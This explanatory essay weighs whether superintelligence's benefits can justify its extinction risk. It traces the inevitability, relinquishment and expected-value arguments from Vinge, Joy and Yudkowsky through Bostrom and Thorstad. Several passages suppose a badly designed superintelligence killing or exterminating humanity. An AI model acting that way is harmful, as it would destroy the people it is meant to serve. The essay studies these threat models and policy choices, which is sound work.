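# Whether the benefits of superintelligence can justify its existential risk, and the argument that it will be built anyway

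## What is being argued, and what do the terms mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. People who think it will soon be built disagree about whether it should be. It might cure most diseases, slow or reverse ageing and make everyone rich, but it might also kill everyone. Some hold that no benefit could justify that risk. One reply, in print since at least 1993, is that superintelligence will be built whatever anyone decides, so the sensible aim is to make its arrival safe. Others answer that people will also die for lack of superintelligence, and that those deaths have to be weighed against the risk.

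By late 2026 the companies closest to building superintelligence were treating the question as a practical one. On 30 November OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and confirmed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. On the same day Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

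### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, but few writers try to say exactly how much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work recurs throughout this dispute, does not draw a line between the two in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and says that his reasoning does not depend on one.

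Whether the distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters depends on how quickly a system would move from one to the other. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. If something like this begins once AI systems match the best human AI researchers, a decision to build AGI is nearly a decision to build superintelligence. If it does not, people could accept AGI and stop there. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers limit how far superintelligence may exceed people and raise the limit as safety methods improve, which depends on developers being able to stop at a chosen point.

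The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence together with the rapid change expected to follow. The term in this sense comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which our old models of the world stop working because minds greater than ours drive progress. It lists four routes to that point: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The Singularity is therefore a wider idea than superintelligent AI, although most of the later argument concerns AI alone. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

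Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom, with programmable machines that might be able to copy themselves. Its advocates hoped for very cheap manufacturing and for medical repair inside cells. People feared that someone would make weapons with it, or that self-copying machines would spread out of control. Early writers on the Singularity often discussed it alongside AI because its promise and danger seemed to be on the same scale as AI's. By 2026 it had largely dropped out of the dispute, but older statements of the arguments mention both technologies.

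An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) popularized the term, applying it to any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Read literally, the definition concerns "Earth-originating" intelligence rather than human beings as such, so it might not count as a catastrophe if machines replaced us and flourished. Most people who worry about AI mean the end of humanity or of its prospects.

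In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that the catastrophe has to be premature extinction, rather than extinction itself. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will become too cold and uniform to support life. On this definition, even the worst outcome is a loss of time and of what people could have done with it, and one can at least try to compare such a loss with others.

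### Three arguments

The case against building runs as follows.

Argument 1: do not build it.

1. Building superintelligence, or molecular nanotechnology, carries a real chance of human extinction.
2. No problem that the technology could solve is bad enough to justify taking such a chance.
3. People are able to leave it unbuilt.

Therefore people should not build superintelligence. This policy is usually called relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology, or to stop developing it.

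Estimates for the first premise vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. But anyone who accepts the second premise as it stands doesn't need an exact figure, because even a 1 percent chance would be too high.

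That absolute premise distinguishes this argument from a more familiar case for a ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to prohibit advanced AI worldwide, and they regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. Someone who believes that can favour a ban while holding ordinary views about risk, just as one can refuse a nearly always fatal operation without thinking that all operations are wrong. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

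Argument 2: it will be built anyway, so make it safe.

1. If superintelligence is possible, someone will build it, whatever any person, company or state decides.
2. What people do beforehand affects whether the first one is safe.
3. Effort should go to what people can change and not to what they cannot.

Therefore people should work to have the first superintelligence built safely. The first premise is called the inevitability claim, and the policy in the conclusion is called safe triggering.

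Vinge's essay contains an early version of the inevitability argument. If the Singularity can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought people had some freedom to set the starting conditions, but was much less sure that anyone would know which ones to choose. He also took seriously the possibility that machines could never be intelligent in the relevant sense, or that hardware would fall far short of what a mind requires. His inevitability claim is therefore about human behaviour, and leaves open whether superintelligence is technically possible.

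Argument 3: both courses are risky, so compare them.

1. If nobody builds superintelligence, people will go on dying of disease and old age, and humanity will still face existential risks from other sources.
2. If somebody builds it, everyone may die, or people may escape most of those hazards and live much better lives.
3. When every course carries a serious risk, people should choose the one with the better prospects overall.

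Whether the benefits of superintelligence can justify its existential risk depends on how large the risks and benefits are, so pointing out that it might be fatal does not settle the question.

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. In 2026, Bostrom called this comparison misleading because a roulette player who puts the gun down walks away unharmed. He compares the choice instead to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but going home also carries a small daily risk that adds up over the months. Whether to operate, and whether to wait for a better surgeon, depends on how these risks compare.

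### Where the arguments conflict

"It will be built anyway" is a claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence, not that the gamble is a good one. A person can think that superintelligence would be the worst mistake in history, agree that no benefit could justify the risk, and still work on safe triggering because they believe nobody has the power to prevent it. Such a person disputes the third premise of relinquishment, that people can abstain, which its advocates often leave unstated. Proving that the risk is too high does not answer that doubt. Even if the world could stop, it would take a separate argument to show that it should.

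Whether abstaining is possible was still disputed at the end of 2026. In November, Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had urged the industry to reconsider the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only choice left is how to build it safely. The forecaster Eli Lifland takes a position in between, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that development should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland thinks we should find out whether superintelligence is inevitable by trying to prevent it, rather than assume so from the start.

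The comparative argument conflicts with relinquishment over a different premise, the one about what could justify the risk. Suppose that Bostrom is right and a world without superintelligence also has some chance of extinction, for instance from new biological weapons. Then a rule that forbids every course with any chance of extinction forbids both building and abstaining, so it can't help anyone choose between them. A defender of relinquishment can reply in two ways. The first is to distinguish between creating a danger and failing to remove an existing one, as most people do in everyday morality. The second is to say that people should take whichever course has the lower chance of extinction. This second position is strong and may well favour not building, but it already involves comparing the risks. It keeps only one part of the absolute premise, that cures and riches count for nothing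 compared with survival.

The two replies are also in some tension. Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it, which assumes that somebody can choose. If the inevitability claim is true, never launching it is not an option, and we can only compare when and how to launch it.

In practice people mix the arguments. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first is about what rivals would do. The other two are part of weighing risks against benefits, and would matter even if there were no rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published two months earlier, combines the two arguments in one sentence, saying that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands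 of authoritarian powers". Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. That fits safe triggering well enough, since a builder who cannot make the system safe has lost the main reason for taking part.

### Expected value, and whose lives count

To compare risky options, most writers use expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Take some made-up figures. If nobody builds superintelligence, the average person alive today has 40 years left. If somebody builds it, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies at once and an 80 percent chance of medicine that gives the average person 100 more years. Counting only years of life, abstaining is worth 40 years per person, and building is worth

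0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80 years.

Building is worth more, and would be at any risk of disaster below 60 percent. At 60 percent, both options are worth 40 years.

A cautious person might object to deciding this way and refuse the bet despite its higher average, because an average of 80 years includes a one-in-five chance that everyone dies together. Amodei also objects that people talk as if building AI meant throwing dice with fixed odds, when the odds depend on how carefully the builders work. He is right that the 20 percent is not fixed, but we can still compare averages by treating a careful launch and a careless one as options with different probabilities.

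A deeper disagreement is about whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, we should count only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. A decision as large as this one would change who meets whom and which children are born, so in practice the view considers only the interests of people already alive. It is appealing because nobody suffers from never having been born. On the impersonal view, we should also count the lives of all possible future people, including those who will exist only if we act in a certain way. This view is appealing because human extinction seems far worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time, since it also prevents all later generations from existing.

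Now suppose the example also counts future people. For each person alive today, 100 more will be born if humanity survives, and each of them will live 80 years whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. That puts another 8,000 years of life at stake per living person. Abstaining is now worth 40 + 8,000 = 8,040 years, and building is worth only 0.8 × (100 + 8,000) = 6,480 years. Counting future people lowers the highest risk worth taking from 60 percent to less than 1 percent.

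The impersonal view can also favour building. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 30 percent chance that humanity destroys itself in some other way before those future people are born, and that a successful superintelligence would remove this danger. Abstaining is then worth only 40 + 0.7 × 8,000 = 5,640 years, so building again has the higher expected value. Future lives make up so much of the total that the gain to the living barely affects it, and the choice depends almost entirely on which course gives humanity the better chance of surviving.

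In his 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. His conclusion that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting therefore concerns the interests of people now alive, not what would be best for all generations together.

The choice of view also determines how much harm delay does. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented most of those deaths, then on the person-affecting view only a substantial gain in safety could justify a year's delay. On the impersonal view, delay does almost no harm as long as humanity survives it. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* reproduces an older utilitarian calculation by Bostrom, in which lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10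 million years.

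## Why did early advocates of the Singularity want to build AI quickly?

Around 2000, some advocates of the Singularity wanted superintelligence within ten years because they expected a different technology to kill everyone first. They feared extinction just as much as people who accept Bostrom's older calculation, who would accept a delay of millions of years for a little more safety. The most outspoken was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, who now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

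### The race against nanotechnology

The other technology was molecular nanotechnology, and the engineer Eric Drexler did much to raise fears about it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen, copy themselves and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces. People came to call this accident "grey goo". Nanotechnology might also be used for weapons. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, published a scenario in which Japan, Europe and the United States race for the technology, and their military strategists are shaken by the wars they imagine being fought with it.

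Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, considered such a war far more likely than grey goo, and far deadlier. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons at top speed and use them at once for blackmail or attack, while other people tried to hack into them or seize them. He thought these weapons would lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely. He admitted that he found it hard to picture how the war would come about and could find no account of the stages the technology would pass through, which is a large gap given that he regarded this war as the main threat to humanity.

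He based his plan on estimates of when each technology would arrive if research continued at its current pace and nobody had created greater-than-human intelligence in the meantime. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, and a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040, so if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. But he thought money and effort could speed up AI relatively easily. He therefore set a deadline of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005, though he did not think these were the most likely dates for its arrival.

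He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed us. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) made a more general case for doing so that did not depend on any particular date. Together, the two documents argue roughly as follows.

1. Sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
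2. People cannot prevent both, and can only affect which comes first.
3. A superintelligence can have a conscience and could protect humanity from later dangers, while a superweapon destroys blindly.
4. At the current rate, nanotechnological weapons will come first.
5. A determined effort could bring AI forward enough to change the order.

Therefore people should build AI as fast as they can.

Yudkowsky defended the first premise by arguing that if humanity survives another thousand years, someone will build an AI or start altering human brains, whatever safeguards are in place. He thought even a nuclear war would probably set civilization back only ten to fifty years, after which the survivors would face the same race. He suggested preserving AI research somewhere it could outlast such a war. In case nanotechnology came first, he also wanted designs ready for self-sufficient space stations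 where some people could survive, and for an AI that would use the enormous computing power of nanotechnological hardware to make up for its lack of intelligence.

One of Yudkowsky's examples compares two courses of action. The first leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 percent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 percent, while the second, more cautious course leads to them with probabilities of 20 and 45 percent. Yudkowsky did not work the example through, but the better choice depends on the value of a world where neither has happened yet, which has a probability of 20 percent under the first course and 35 percent under the second. If the Singularity is worth 100, the war 0, and a world still waiting for one or the other *x*, then the first course is worth 50 + 0.2*x* and the second 45 + 0.35*x*. The cautious course is therefore better if *x* is more than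 about 33, which means that a world still waiting has better than about a one-in-three chance of reaching a good Singularity later. Yudkowsky expected a world left to itself to end in destruction by nanotechnological weapons, so he had little reason to value the extra time.

### The case against delay

Yudkowsky considered trying to delay nanotechnology, which seems a simpler way to stop it from killing us than building a superintelligence first, but he rejected the idea for several reasons. He argued that a ban in the Western democracies would leave development to rogue states or terrorists. He favoured stopping the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as with nuclear weapons, but thought it suicidal for a country to refuse to develop them. Regulating nanotechnology would also make it easier to regulate AI. Some technologists had the opposite fear, that AI would exterminate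 humanity and nanotechnology would save it, and he thought that if each camp sabotaged the other, less far-sighted people would end up in charge. Finally, AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

Drexler had already given the first of these reasons. He put off publishing his ideas because he worried about misuse, until he saw that several fields were heading towards nanotechnology anyway. He concluded that there was no practical way to prevent it. If one country outlawed the research, others would carry on, perhaps underground, since small-scale research was becoming cheaper and easier. Yudkowsky's own plans are an example of what both men predicted. He wrote that his AI project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China if American law became too inconvenient.

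Yudkowsky also objected to delaying AI itself because people would die in the meantime. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way. He thought humanity would gain nothing from the delay, because a later generation would face the same options.

This last step is weak because a later generation might face the same choice but know much more about how to build superintelligence safely. Its position would be like that of Bostrom's heart patient who waits for a better surgeon. To show that delay is useless, one has to show that the odds of a good outcome stay the same, as well as the options.

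In 2000 the possibility that AI might kill everyone did little to slow Yudkowsky down. He had once been sure that a superintelligent being would also be supremely ethical. When he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he still thought this was probably true, though he was no longer sure that it would mean kindness to us. He even said that if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that everyone could share, because dying to make something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. Few people would agree, but on this view the arrival of machines that were better than us, or that knew better than us what was good, would not be a disaster in the way that a war is.

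### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for the opposite policy. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy dated his alarm to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was much more hopeful about the same technologies. A report published by IATP, a farm-policy institute, quotes Joy as saying that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative" he could see. He compared technologists to the physicists who had built the atomic bomb and lost control of events, and he thought technologists should stop and think before they did the same.

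Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Max More, a founder of the transhumanist movement to which Yudkowsky also belonged, had already called Joy's call for relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). But if Kurzweil's guidelines could bind every dangerous developer, the world would be capable of much of the cooperation that a ban requires, and if they could not, someone could ignore them and cause the catastrophe anyway. A defender of Kurzweil could answer that a single violation may defeat a ban, whereas oversight is useful even when only most developers comply, as long as those developers can protect everyone from the rest. That answer is reasonable for technologies that can be defended against.

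Yudkowsky (2001) gave the fullest reply in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where he objected to Joy's use of the word "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could also end world hunger, and much more easily. At most, he argued, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep getting cheaper and more powerful until countries outside the agreement, then small groups, and eventually a lone programmer could build AI. He challenged anyone who thought they could stop the progress of computing to start by abolishing nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

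Joy thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb should have stopped, but Yudkowsky thought that if the democracies had refused to develop nuclear weapons, they might have handed victory to Hitler, or later to Stalin. Both could be right, since a weapon can be a disaster for the world and still be one that no country dares to leave to its enemies. Elsewhere in the same work, Yudkowsky wrote that trying to prevent an invention makes sense only if delaying it a few years is worth having it appear first in the hands of people who ignored the ban. By that test, relinquishment could still make sense if the delay is long or if the people who comply are no safer than those who don't.

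### From speed to safety

*Creating Friendly AI* also marks a change in Yudkowsky's position. By 2001 he accepted that a badly designed superintelligence could be an existential risk, and the work proposes at length how to design an AI that reliably benefits people, which he called Friendly AI. He still wanted it before nanotechnology, but for a reason that did not depend on the date. He argued that safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. A Friendly AI could, for example, work on defences against nanotechnological weapons while refusing to design the weapons.

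He also rejected the idea that an existential risk is never worth taking. He warned that people who find all such risks equally unacceptable may prefer a hopeless attempt to avoid risk altogether. His example compares a policy that carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe with one that has a 5 percent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 percent chance of leading to a 90 percent risk. The second policy ends in catastrophe 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of the time. This is a fair warning to anyone who backs a ban without asking what happens if it fails. But the numbers are invented, and the case for building depends on whether Friendly AI really is the lower-risk option.

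Yudkowsky thought delay would not improve those odds, for two reasons. First, faster computers make it easier to build an AI but do not obviously make it easier to build a Friendly one. With enough computing power, people could produce AI by something like artificial evolution, without understanding what they had made. Second, he expected safety to add little work. He predicted that even a hurried project would spend at least ten times as much programming effort on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one.

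He also distrusted government regulation, because he did not think anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. He recommended that people choose the technology they wanted first and help speed up its development. This approach is practical for a small group because each extra researcher or donor makes some difference to a project, whereas a ban achieves little until its supporters have enough political power to impose it.

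In late 2002 Yudkowsky decided that he had been badly wrong. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes realizing what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done if anyone had managed to build them. He compares himself to a man who had intended to load a gun, put it to his own head and pull the trigger. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed without complete knowledge, and had even allowed for a fundamental mistake, but he had never really believed that the mistake could kill everyone. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew that it was safe. In the discussion below the essay he explained that he wanted a precise definition of what it meant for an AI to be Friendly and a mathematical proof that the initial design met it, assuming that the computer chips worked properly, but that he did not require absolute certainty.

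The change also affected how he thought about rivals. He had once argued that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to others that did not care about it. By 2008 he suspected that, to people who said this, being beaten felt much more real than killing six billion people themselves. He thought that being the best of the available projects was no protection, because even the best project could fall short of what was needed to prevent disaster.

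Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, disagreed. He replied that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on finishing the safety work first would lose the race and have little effect on the future. Carl Shulman, who later wrote about AI risk with Yudkowsky, took a middle view in the same discussion. He said that it is not a mistake to cut back on precautions to beat someone more reckless if the gain really outweighs the added danger, but that people go wrong when they apply the argument in a biased way. I think Shulman's view is the best of the three.

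Building a dangerous AI before a rival does may save lives if the rival's design is more dangerous, but if a design is certain to kill everyone, it makes no difference who builds it first.

Yudkowsky still did not support relinquishment after his reversal. In 2000 he had helped to start a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, to carry out his plan. In the Institute's short paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) mention Joy's proposal but argue that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it would bring. The Institute therefore worked mainly to promote AI whose benevolent motives would remain stable as it improved itself.

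This is a clear statement of safe triggering, and it is much more modest than the 1999 plan. The argument no longer includes nanotechnology or a deadline. The paper expresses little confidence that human-level AI will arrive within a few decades. It also calls for better methods of international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. But "difficult to enforce" is a weaker claim than "impossible", and the paper does not try to show that a treaty would be harder to achieve than a provably benevolent superintelligence. Yudkowsky continued to doubt that laws could do much. In a later interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

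### After the deadline

Neither superintelligence nor molecular nanotechnology arrived in 2010. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, still considered the Singularity the most likely future for the relatively near term, barring a catastrophe. Nanotechnology in a looser sense was doing well, but Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked into the risks, distinguishes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and microscopes that can move single atoms from molecular nanotechnology. None of them lets anyone program a machine to manufacture large objects with atomic precision. Nobody had built such a machine by 2020 either, so the outcome fell outside Yudkowsky's 95 percent range.

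There had been reasons for caution about the forecast. According to notes of a 2015 conversation between Drexler and Open Philanthropy, *Engines of Creation* had a less conservative standard of proof than his later technical book, *Nanosystems*. In 2004 Drexler published a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines, and said that nobody could build runaway ones with the tools then available.

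The missed deadline refutes the particular case for hurrying made in 2000. If Yudkowsky's group had built a seed AI by 2010 as planned, along the lines of his early designs, and he was right in 2002 about what those designs would do, the AI would have killed everyone. The group would have built it to prevent a war that was not about to happen. Going slowly turned out to be much safer than he had thought.

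Getting the date wrong does not refute the claim that someone will eventually create a superweapon or a superintelligence. But without a date, that claim gives nobody a reason to hurry. Building one might take centuries, and people could use that time to make AI safe. Anyone arguing for urgency would then have to point to another danger that is close and serious, such as engineered diseases, and show that AI will reduce that danger more than it adds to it.

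The history of nanotechnology is also evidence against the view that strong incentives make a technology inevitable. Governments and companies had strong reasons to want it, and nobody banned it, yet it did not arrive. Incentives may ensure that people try to build something, but not that they succeed. This gives little support to relinquishment, however, because nanotechnology failed to arrive only because nobody knew how to build it. Its history does not show whether people can agree not to build something they know how to build, nor does it test the prediction that a ban would drive the work to rogue states.

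Yudkowsky's change of mind weakened the argument more than the passage of time did. He had preferred a superintelligence to a superweapon on the assumption that the superintelligence would have a conscience, or at least that its arrival would not be a disaster. Once he accepted that a badly designed AI would kill everyone, AI could itself be the superweapon, and he had no reason to want it first unless it was safe. A safe superintelligence might still be the best protection against other dangers, but that is a reason to work on safety, and it favours speed only if the safety work can keep up.

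Yudkowsky also argued that people die while AI remains unbuilt. This argument never depended on nanotechnology, so it still applies after the missed deadline. It was secondary in his case for building AI quickly, but by 2026 it had become central to Bostrom's.

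## Is any benefit worth a risk to all future generations?

Some people who say that no benefit could justify a risk of extinction hold an absolute rule that nobody should ever add to the chance of extinction, however small the increase and however large the benefit. Others think extinction is so much worse than other losses that only an enormous benefit could outweigh even a small chance of it. The absolute rule cannot guide a choice in which not building superintelligence also risks extinction. Weighing the risks and benefits of each option can still guide that choice, and on some assumptions it requires almost as much caution as the absolute rule.

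### The absolute rule

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), a book on the ethics of modern technology, the philosopher Hans Jonas held that nobody may ever stake the existence or essence of humanity as a whole, according to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He thought our power to change the world had outgrown our ability to foresee the results, so we should pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Turner and Hartzell complain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that he does not say how much more.

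Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the rule a mathematical form in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They were writing about crops, but they intended the rule for anything that might cause "ruin", a loss from which nobody can recover. They measure a harm by how much it destroys and for how long, so they treat extinction, which lasts forever, as an infinite harm. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. The gains from a technology are finite, so they can't make up for the risk.

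But if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it has an infinite expected loss. If building superintelligence carried a 10 percent chance of extinction and not building it carried a 1 percent chance, the two expected losses would be equal, and someone who reasons this way could not conclude that the 1 percent risk is better.

Taleb and colleagues' partial answer is that we can treat some natural dangers as having practically no chance of ending life, because life has survived natural variations for three billion years. This may be fair for volcanoes, but nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are too recent to have such a record.

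They also argue that someone who accepts a small chance of ruin once has no reason to refuse it the next time. After 10,000 gambles that each carry a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin, the chance of having been ruined is 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as the gambling continues. This is a better argument for caution because it doesn't depend on the harm being infinite. It counts against companies releasing a stronger AI system every few months and accepting the risk each time. But it also counts against living with nuclear weapons year after year, and a superintelligence that removed such dangers might need to be launched only once.

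Turner and Hartzell report a more general objection from the philosopher Neil Manson. If we must not do anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe, then we must not take precautions either, because any precaution might lead to a catastrophe in the long run. Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God to avoid any chance of eternal suffering, faces a similar objection, because for all we know God punishes people who believe for that reason.

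A defender of the rule could exclude far-fetched catastrophes by requiring some evidence of danger. But then someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard is high, the rule no longer covers the technologies it was meant for, new ones that scientists do not yet understand. For superintelligence, there is some evidence of danger on both sides.

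A rule of always choosing the course with the lowest chance of extinction gives guidance, but it would forbid a cure for every disease if the cure raised that chance by one in a trillion. Most defenders of precaution want to allow exceptions. Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that the two obvious ways of doing so conflict with plausible conditions on rational choice.

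Suppose we ignore any difference in risk smaller than one in a million. Someone proposes 10,000 steps, each of which brings some benefit and adds a risk of one in ten million. We prefer taking each step to stopping before it. But together the steps add a risk of one in a thousand, which we would refuse if someone offered us all of them at once, so our preferences are circular.

Suppose instead that we accept any risk below a fixed limit of one in a million. A thousand projects that each carry half that risk can all pass, although together they carry a risk of about one in two thousand. To prevent this, a government would have to judge all its possible present and future policies together, and as Stefánsson says, no government can do that. A defender of precaution can reject Stefánsson's conditions. But someone who weighs risks against benefits avoids both problems, because they count every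 small addition to the risk.

### Astronomical waste

To weigh extinction against other things, we need some idea of how much would be lost. In 2003 Bostrom estimated this loss in an argument about what he called "astronomical waste". He began with an apparent reason to settle space quickly. The stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilization could use to support worthwhile lives, so every moment of delay wastes potential lives.

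The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimated that a civilization with advanced molecular nanotechnology could use the energy of one star to perform 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If computers can simulate people, the supercluster could therefore support

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ people at a time.

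If each simulated person lives for a century, a century's delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Someone who doubts that simulated people would be conscious can count only biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, delay still means losing more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. Extinction eliminates a civilization's entire future, rather than just the early part lost to a delay.

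To compare the two losses, suppose that the value of the future accrues evenly over *T* years. A delay of *t* years then loses a fraction *t*/*T* of that value. Lowering the chance of extinction by *p* gains a fraction *p* of it. The delay is worthwhile if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that

*t* < *pT*.

Galaxies last for billions of years, so this example sets *T* at one billion years. If *p* is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

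The number of lives per second doesn't affect this result. If the future is a thousand times more populous, delay and extinction each lose a thousand times as many lives, so the comparison stays the same. The formula slightly overstates the loss from delay, because delay loses lives only if humanity survives. If waiting raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent, the exact limit is *pT*/0.81, or about 12 million years.

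The result depends on several assumptions. Future lives must be worth living on the whole, and they must count equally regardless of when they occur or whether the people would have existed anyway. Delay must postpone the good future without making it worse. If civilization declines or becomes a permanent tyranny during the delay, the loss is much greater than the lost time.

The most important assumption is that *p* is the total reduction in risk, after accounting for any danger that people face during the delay. Suppose that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying itself in each year without superintelligence. About ten years of waiting would then cancel a gain of one percentage point in the safety of the launch. Waiting the full ten million years could be worthwhile only if civilization were already extraordinarily safe.

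### How much future is there to lose?

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that future people count, but he doubts that we can protect as many of them as Bostrom supposes. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) starts with a simple model in which each century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Humanity can expect the equivalent of only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

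Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but cannot affect the risk in later centuries. This gives us an additional chance *fr* of surviving the century. If we survive, we gain the value of this century and of the expected future after it, which together come to

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.

The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human existence, because the people we save will face the same danger in every later century.

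On this model, lowering a 20 percent risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/0.2, or a twentieth of a century. That would justify a delay of about five years instead of ten million. A higher risk makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable in Thorstad's model, although people usually cite high estimates of existential risk as a reason to work on reducing it. He also considers futures that get better over time. At a risk of 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at today's value if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time.

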